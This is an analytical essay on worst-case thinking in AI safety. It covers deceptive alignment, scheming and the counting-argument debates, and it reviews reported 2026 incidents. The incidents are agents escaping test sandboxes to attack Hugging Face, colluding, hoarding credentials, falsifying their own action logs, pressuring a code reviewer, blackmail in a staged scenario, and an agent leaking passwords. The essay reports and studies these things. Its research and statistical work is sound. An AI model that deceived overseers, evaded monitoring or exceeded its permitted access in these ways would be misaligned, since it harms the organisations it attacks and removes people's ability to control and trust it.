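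The last circumstance is a design problem in which the solution for the worst case also solves the milder ones, as a strong lock or a long cryptographic key does. This approach fails when the milder cases are of a different kind, as Covid-19 was for planners who had prepared for a severe influenza. It can also fail because protection against one worst case makes another possible. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors against hijackers. Crew members could enter a code to get in if the pilots fell ill, but someone in the cockpit could block the code, in case a hijacker had forced a crew member to reveal it. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used this feature to lock his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

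## Whether the security mindset fits the training of AI systems

Some people who warn about advanced AI expect a powerful system to search for gaps in its safeguards as a human attacker would, which would make otherwise rare failures likely. Critics reply that nobody is searching for gaps while developers train a system, so rare failures stay rare. Both may be right, the critics about training and the others about a system that is already powerful.

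### What Yudkowsky added to Schneier

Yudkowsky set out his version of the security mindset in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The essay is a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral divides Schneier's security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. Deep security means finding the assumptions a system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

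Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could hide seven keys in seven places, but a thief who can read the whole disk will probably get them all. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so the design doesn't rely on the file staying secret.

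Coral suggests writing down why a system is supposed to be safe, in terms that say nothing about success or failure. "Nobody can guess the password" might become four statements: each password is as hard to guess as 50 random binary digits, the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, an attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. He can then make at most

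30 × 86,400 × 300,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^11 guesses.

There are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible passwords, so his chance of guessing a particular one is about one in 1,400. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which of the four statements she doubts. LessWrong's page on the *Security Mindset* describes the aim as an argument that reaches a useful guarantee from few assumptions, each very certain.

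Deep security doesn't require a high estimate of danger. Companies used to send email from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, until someone registered the domain and began receiving their bounced messages, some with bank statements attached. Amber concludes that attacks that sound ridiculous are sometimes likelier than they seem. Coral disagrees. Like the locksmith, she applies a worst-case standard, and she would avoid the address even if she had no idea what happens to bounced mail, because a different design means she doesn't need to know.

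Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He had once proposed measuring how fast such a system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to doubted that it could improve so quickly. Yudkowsky answered that no design should depend on that guess. He said the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, however fast it improved. Someone who thinks a sudden breakthrough very unlikely could accept this design, provided the interruptions weren't too burdensome.

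He argues that AI needs such care because the danger in security comes less from an enemy than from optimization, which is any process that strongly selects for particular outcomes. Such a process reaches possibilities that the designers never imagined. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, makes a similar comparison. An AI system more capable than its designers might find unforeseen ways to achieve its goal, much as a computer attacker looks for creative ways around a defense.

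### The million-to-one drone company

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral puts the odds against his building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. She thinks tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the probability of success from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent. Coral therefore advises against spending effort on hopeless projects.

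Unlike the advice about email addresses, this is a forecast. Coral makes it because Topaz doesn't imagine failures unless prompted, his system is too new for him to copy established practices, and security takes time that his competitors may not spend. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but the figure of a million to one comes from a fictional character, and the essay has no record of similar projects to support it.

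One reader doubted that lax security is usually a mistake. He wrote that companies know roughly how much they lose to fraud each year and buy precautions to match, so a standard suited to designing one program may not suit a whole organization's budget. Coral partly agrees. She says it can be sensible to fix bugs as they appear in a product that handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. The comparison with AI therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the optimization, because human extinction, unlike a bank customer's losses to fraud, could not be compensated afterward.

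### From a security mindset to 90 percent

*P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the security mindset as a reason for a high probability. Its writer puts the chance of catastrophe, if anyone builds AGI, at about 90 percent. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who applies Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will, should see that making AGI safe is very difficult.
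2. Four problems remain unsolved: choosing the right objective, getting the system to adopt it, preventing misuse, and coordinating when there are several powerful systems.
3. A promising approach to one or two of these problems leaves the others unsolved.
4. A system more capable than people could exploit the smallest flaw, so the solutions must be perfect.
5. Catastrophe is therefore the default outcome.

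Murphy's law is a good assumption for a designer, but it isn't evidence about what will happen. The fourth step also assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove, since a system exploits flaws in its safeguards only if it has some reason to work against them.

Even if all four problems are unsolved, the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely each one is to cause it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

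1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 percent.

A 90 percent chance of catastrophe would require about a 44 percent chance of failing to solve each problem. A reader objected that the essay never argues for the separate problems in this way. The writer replied that nobody claims to have solved any of them. But this doesn't show that developers will fail to solve them in time, or that a partial solution would be fatal.

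The opposite framing can bias the answer just as much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by listing things that would all have to go wrong. The essay's writer thought this method assumed safety from the start. If six such steps each have a 60 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is about 5 percent. People can get very different answers from the same facts depending on whether they list ways to fail or conditions for failure, as the research on unpacking would lead us to expect.

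The writer attributed low estimates to ignorance, wishful thinking, a desire to sound respectable, or lack of a security mindset. The writer also offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the probability was 10 percent or less. The same reader thought this was one-sided, because he knew of no such argument for a figure above 10 percent either.

### Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst

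Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI safety, thought his colleagues were confusing several reasons for assuming the worst in alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separated these reasons and noted that each calls for a different answer when someone says that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason to assume the worst | Example | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
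|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | Ten clever people check a hostile AI's proposals for tricks | It would be a strange action, but a powerful search is looking for actions like it |
| Most of what you could select is bad | Most models that training could find are misaligned | It isn't far-fetched, so we should discuss how common such models are |
| You want a general solution | Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will probably work in easier ones |
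| You want your work to make the most difference | A researcher who expects success works on the worse scenarios | Perhaps, but this is where I can help most |
| Many small risks add up | A terrorist joins the people who label the training data | It probably won't happen, but we should still prevent it |

Shlegeris also mentioned the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their projects. He credited Ryan Greenblatt with this reason and Mary Phuong with dividing the subject into two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the cases where they do.

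Researchers can assume the worst in their work and still be quite optimistic. For example, they may design a training method assuming that nobody can inspect a model's inner workings, because they want a method that doesn't depend on inspection. They may well expect good inspection tools to exist.

Researchers can have reason to study scenarios other than the ones they expect, because their work may make more difference there. In Yudkowsky's "Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve," the probability of success, p, follows a logistic curve, so a small amount of progress raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work raises p about 25 times as much in the middle of the curve. A researcher who thinks success likely should therefore concentrate on scenarios worse than he expects,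 and one who thinks it unlikely should concentrate on better ones. Because both may end up studying similar scenarios, we can't infer how worried researchers are from the scenarios they study.

Small risks can together be a reason to expect trouble as well as to work on preventing it. Shlegeris guessed that there might be 100 scenarios as plausible as the one with a terrorist among the labelers. If each had an independent one in 500 chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent. That figure depends on both the number of scenarios and the probability of each, and imagining more scenarios doesn't show how probable they are.

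Two readers later reviewed the post for LessWrong. One thought it was a list with no clear thread and that it never explained the deeper differences between the reasons. The other said he hadn't realized he was muddled about the subject until he read it.

### Hostile models and hostile training

A few days before publishing, Shlegeris had noticed himself confusing a search that aims for harmful options with a set of options that contains harmful ones. Developers train most current AI models by gradient descent, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it does slightly better on its training examples. A misaligned model might try to kill people, he wrote, but "SGD isn't trying to kill you". The danger depends on how common hostile models are among those that could survive training, not on whether any exist.

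A worst-case standard suits people supervising a hostile model, but developers who want to know how likely training is to produce one need a base rate. Suppose a hostile model has ten ways to get past its supervisors. If they block nine, it will use the tenth, and they have gained almost nothing. But suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, ten of which are hostile. If the developers change the training so that it can't produce nine of those ten, the chance of getting a hostile model falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. (The figures are invented.)

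Shlegeris agreed with Yudkowsky about systems that optimize against people, and he didn't conclude that training was safe. If most of the models that training can produce are misaligned, developers will probably get a misaligned one even without an adversary.

### Pope's 99 percent

In March 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent, used a similar distinction to argue that the security mindset is a poor guide to alignment. A computer defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. But gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a training method, so Pope thought a method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time would be very close to a full solution.

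He accepted that AI systems have adversaries once they are in use. Users deliberately look for ways to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, for example, but the chatbot doesn't try to trick itself. He also didn't think a system needed to resist every possible attack. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. We look at whether people try to avoid such situations.

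Pope also doubted that intuitions from computer security carry over to other fields. Machine learning has produced many results that surprised experts, and he thought a security mindset would be a terrible approach to teaching children good values. One reader suggested that he look into childproofing. That is a fair point about keeping children safe, but the reader admitted that it isn't really about their values.

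The most serious reply to Pope is that a failed training run may itself produce an adversary. Pope agreed, and said that a security mindset would be appropriate once a misaligned AI existed. But a hostile model that training might have produced can't interfere with the run that is supposed to avoid producing it. He wanted developers to find methods that don't create hostile systems, rather than safeguards that could hold against any hostile system. Yudkowsky wants this too. In his 2017 dialogue, Coral says that an AI system should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about how hard it is to build such a system.

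The reader who had mentioned childproofing also argued that choosing the training examples and the measure of success requires a security mindset. He wrote that training is neutral but only a few choices lead to an aligned system, so whoever chooses has to think about what the resulting AI will do. His argument assumes that good choices are rare, which Pope doesn't accept.

Pope's comparison between defenses and training methods seems right, but he is too relaxed about the remaining 1 percent. If developers train 30 powerful systems by a method that fails independently 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. The failures may not be independent, because a mistake in the method could affect every system trained with it. Developers also can't know that a method works 99 percent of the time unless they can recognize its failures, which would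 be difficult if a misaligned model could behave well until training was over.

### How a model could become an adversary during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how training could produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which might differ from the one its developers were training for. If the model understood its situation, it might pursue the developers' objective temporarily so that training wouldn't change its own. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

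Their example is a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training lasts two rounds, and three more rounds follow. If the robot goes to B during training, the developers will change it so that it always goes to A. A robot that goes to B in the first round therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training rounds can reach B in all three later rounds.

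"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, it must understand to some degree the objective its training rewards, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The paper warns that showing these conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

If a model did meet the conditions, Pope's separation between training and its results would be less clear. Gradient descent still wouldn't be an enemy, but the developers would be training a model that had a reason to hide its objective from them. Once the model behaved perfectly, training would put little pressure on that objective to change.

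Hubinger and colleagues argued that deceptive alignment might be easier to reach than real alignment, because many different objectives would produce good behavior in training and few of them match the intended one. They added that a deceptive model might be simpler, since it can look up what its developers want instead of storing all of it. But they also said that a deceptive model has to spend effort looking for a chance to defect, so training that rewards quick answers should favor an honest one. They called this analysis speculative.

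### Counting possible goals

Joe Carlsmith stated the counting argument more directly in a report on AI systems that might scheme, meaning that they pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal. So there are more possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

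Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, showing it the answers to 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A rule that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs. Almost all such rules are therefore useless on new pairs, but the network still learned to add.

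The bad networks do exist, so their absence can't explain this. Another team deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often very similar to the ones that ordinary training produces, but ordinary training doesn't end up with them. This is good evidence for Shlegeris's point that the existence of bad models matters less than how often training produces them.

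Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. They also objected to imagining that an AI has a separate compartment that could hold any goal. In their view, "goal" is just a useful description of how a system behaves. They imagined a hospital system that draws up many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This would fail the patients without any scheming by the system, and they thought it would be very unlikely to blackmail the hospital's administrators.

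"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" puts the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Its criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify so low a figure, because refuting an argument for a danger doesn't show that the danger is tiny. The paper also gives some positive reasons, for instance that a network's answers usually change little when its inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing that nobody could stop it. But it leaves a fuller treatment of them for later, and the brief version can't support an estimate of 0.1 percent.

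Defenders of counting replied that nobody should count every possibility equally, because many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones. If we weight possibilities by how many settings produce them, we would expect a network to learn addition, so its success is no evidence against the revised argument. One reader added that arithmetic is a poor comparison, because a wrong rule for addition eventually gives wrong answers, while a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He conceded that scheming takes extra computation, and that counting would provide negligible evidence about systems that couldn't scheme.

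A skeptic pointed to an experiment in which an AI system trained on a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the system learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the system learned to collect it. Countless bizarre rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the system learned the natural one. The experiment supports both sides a little, because the system's first rule was also simple and fitted its training but was still wrong.

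*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compared the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a triangle with equal sides whose corners touch the edge of a circle, and the chance that a random line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is one third if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, one half if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to draw the line. Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that are safe depends on how we describe the goals, and developers don't pick them from a list.

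A critic replied that friendly goals would still be rare under almost any reasonable description. The post's writer answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produced legs without much difficulty. He still thought that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers train systems.

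In an illustration with made-up figures, the critic suggested that a random superintelligent network might have a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. He put the chance at about 20 percent for a network that starts from a model trained on existing data, and at perhaps 50 percent after further training. On any estimate like this, the effect of training matters far more than the number of possible goals. We can learn about that effect by observing how real systems behave, though the evidence would be harder to interpret if a model could hide its goals.

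### Positions since 2025

The counting argument is also part of the case that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website explains why an AI would aim at something other than what its training rewarded: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) summarized the book's thesis as the claim that AI systems trained roughly as they are now will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

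Barnett and colleagues complained that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. They have a stake in the answer, because critics of their AI company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world. They first published their essay on the company's website. Their complaint resembles Herley's about security advice. It is a good reason to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what they expect to see before a catastrophe, but being hard to test doesn't make a claim unlikely. Predictions that alignment will keep working in much more powerful systems are also hard to test in advance.

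In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it much power. They recommend ordinary safety engineering, including the security principle that a system should have only the access it needs, and policies that help society withstand failures. Security professionals would recognize these measures, which don't require a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if competing companies give AI systems wide access before testing them properly, or if a system can behave well in trials and differently afterward.

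Schneier's own view of AI doesn't fully match either side's. In 2023 he signed a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After newspapers reported that the signatories feared extinction, he wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed that risk. He thought AI's risks were comparable to those of pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic. He gave no probability, so his view is hard to compare with Pope's 5 percent or the forum writer's 90 percent.

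Schneier's rule that whoever proposes a change should justify it over the status quo doesn't settle who has the burden of proof, because both sides can invoke it. *P(doom|AGI) is high* argues that AI companies must prove their products safe because they are introducing something new. An opponent of the moratorium it calls for can reply that companies are already developing AI, so whoever wants to stop them is proposing the change. They disagree about whether the status quo is a world without superintelligent machines or one where people are free to build them. Whichever side has to justify its choice must show that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, which requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

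## Imagined AI failures and how often they have been observed

Some failures that AI safety researchers had imagined for years happened to real organizations in 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into companies' computers, tried to deceive strangers and worked together without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Researchers also measured another feared harm, that chatbots would let beginners do advanced virus work, and it looked much smaller than experts had forecast. These findings don't show how often serious failures happen in ordinary use, which is harder to find out.

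### Demonstrations, elicited rates and ordinary use

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI assistant might delete its customer records. If researchers got the assistant to do so once, in any setting, they would prove that the failure is possible, as a proof of concept does in computer security. The failure rate could still be one in ten or one in a billion.

The researchers could also write a test in which deleting records is the easiest way to finish a job, run it 100 times and find deletions in 30 runs. That 30 percent is an elicited rate, meaning how often a behavior appears in tests built to bring it out. Researchers can use it to predict roughly what will happen in more runs of the same test, compare two models or check whether a new safeguard helps. It doesn't predict how many records the company will lose, because employees may hardly ever create the situation in the test.

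For that, the company needs the rate in ordinary use, which it could estimate by checking a random sample of its employees' sessions. Even that estimate applies only until the employees use the assistant for different work or the developer replaces the model.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is a well-known source of elicited rates. In one scenario, a model working as an assistant at a fictional company learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. The share of runs that end in blackmail is an elicited rate because the researchers wrote the scenario to see whether a model would do this.

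Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thought such results reveal little about how often models would behave this way elsewhere (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, *Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). They noted that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, according to the study's supplementary materials. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do without being told to. A scenario that leaves the model only one way to reach its goal is better evidence of capability than of propensity.

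"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on scheming AI to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which seemed to be a creative use of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. The striking examples had persuaded people because nobody had counted the unimpressive ones.

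Summerfield and colleagues found similar anecdotes about AI. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. It is less well known that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models played chess against a powerful program and sometimes cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and a model may make those just because it is bad at chess.

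They also wanted more control conditions. If researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep working. This might be self-preservation, or it might be how models handle any two conflicting instructions. Researchers could check by asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If its responses are just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is not evidence of self-preservation.

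Some of the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticized had already accepted part of the criticism. One team, whose model hid an insider trade from its manager, wrote that it was offering a single example to show that the behavior exists and was drawing no conclusions about how likely it is. Summerfield and colleagues did not argue that scheming was unlikely in future systems.

A contrived test can still be useful. Engineers crash cars into concrete blocks at a fixed speed to learn what happens to the passengers, not to estimate how often drivers hit concrete blocks. The complaint about contrived settings therefore applies mainly to people who quote an elicited rate as a forecast. The lack of controls is a more serious problem, because without them researchers can't tell what they have elicited.

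The year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, several AI agents did serious things that no researcher had scripted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

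METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies.

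The attack supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. He expected a capable system to find routes to its goal that its designers had never considered, and these agents did. They were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

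This differs from the schemer Carlsmith described, which behaves well in training to gain power later, but there were some similarities. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. METR found that agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

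The 700 attackers were somewhere around 1 to 4 percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The agents recruited one another, and most of the 700 would probably never have attacked Hugging Face alone, so this percentage is not a reliable attack rate. An estimate of how often a large batch of tests will end in an attack should count this as one event.

### Six runs out of 141,006

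After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Four of the six involved the same company, and in those runs the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that the model had published ran on 15 real computers.

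Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. Much of the time, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

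This account fits a comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had made. An actor who plays a gangster on stage reveals nothing about how he behaves at home, and the same may be true of a model that plays a hacker in a story. But the comparison is less reassuring here, because the companies' computers really were broken into, whatever the model believed they were. In the four runs against one company, Opus 4.7 also recognized at some point that the systems were real, but this did not make it stop. A newer model did stop when it worked this out. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the milder interpretation, warned against concluding much from three incidents and was arranging for METR to review them.

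Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, under the mixture of conditions in its tests. The two organizations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed both.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), also published in August, gives a much higher rate. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that some of the attempts had come close to succeeding.

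Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, called this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. The name suits AISI's explanation that the agents did these things to complete their assigned task.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 4 to 14 percent. This is an elicited rate, and people have to read such rates carefully.

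To begin with, 8 percent is not the rate for any particular model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The average depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the average would have been about 21 percent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent.

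The zero in the last row doesn't mean that the other five models would never do such a thing. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a clean record of n trials is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 44 runs, it gives

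3 / 44 ≈ 0.07.

The five models together could therefore have a failure rate of up to about 7 percent, nearly as high as the overall average. If AISI divided the runs evenly among them, each model had only about nine. The rule is only approximate for so few runs, and by the exact calculation any one of the models could have a rate of up to 28 percent. Testers would need about 3 million independent runs without a failure to show that it happens less than once in a million runs.

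The runs in the exercise were not independent either. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the interval would widen to about 3 to 20 percent.

The test conditions matter even more than the statistics. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behavior was under other conditions.

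### From the test to ordinary use

To estimate how often agents do this in general, we have to multiply the rate in each set of conditions by how common those conditions are, then add the results:

P(action) = P(test conditions) × P(action in test conditions) + P(other conditions) × P(action in other conditions).

Suppose that one agent session in 1,000 resembles AISI's exercise, with a hard hacking task, an open connection and no filters. (This figure is invented.) Using AISI's 8 percent, those sessions contribute

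0.001 × 0.08 = 0.00008,

or about one unsanctioned action in 12,500 sessions. Someone who quoted 8 percent as the general rate would be overstating this contribution a thousandfold.

But the other 999 sessions might contribute more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into infrastructure. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If ordinary conditions reduced AISI's rate 100-fold, to 0.08 percent, the other sessions would contribute about 0.0008, ten times as much as the dangerous ones. This estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI's test still asked the models to hack something and most people don't. But it shows that common conditions can contribute more than rare ones even when their failure rate is much lower.

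Few reported cases come from ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Later in the year, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, though no patient records were found, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists this among several incidents from training or evaluation, including one in which an agent altered another organization's database. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case that may have come from ordinary use. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency was investigating an allegation that an AI agent had logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data.

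The cases from offices are more mundane. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that sent a company's passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks, because its instructions pointed to a file that contained them. In a second case, an employee asked an assistant whether there was another way into documents the company had blocked, and there was. The employee had suggested the workaround, so this is only partly a failure of the AI. Both stories come from a company that monitors how businesses use AI, and they don't show how often such failures happen.

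Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has compiled a list of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that by 30 October the list contained 59 incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026. Calculating a rate would also require the number of sessions agents ran in those months.

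The count of 59 is also almost certainly too low. A case reaches the list only if someone notices and discloses it. If people noticed one incident in ten and disclosed half of those (both figures are invented), 59 reports would mean 1,180 incidents. Disclosure took a median of 70 days, so many incidents from the late summer would not yet have been public. Only 12 percent of the listed incidents came with the exact model and version, so most are hard to connect to any test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish such facts, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

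### A biology trial that fell short of the forecast

AI companies and governments have worried that chatbots could help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. Models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts. But someone who can look up the right answer may still fail in the laboratory, so researchers set out to measure the difference.

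Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others could use only the internet.

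Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had assumed a much larger effect when they decided how many people to recruit. A separate survey had asked biology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, what they expected.

| | With AI | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 21.6 points |
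| Survey forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% | 15.0 points |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |

By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 9 points in favor of the internet group to 6 points in favor of the AI group. The experts had forecast a difference of 15 points, which is well outside this range, so on this measure they expected a larger effect than the models of 2025 produced.

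The forecasters' clearest mistake was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed at all. They may have been right about how much AI would change the success rate. Their survey answers implied that AI would multiply it by 2.25, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial is compatible with any multiplier from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

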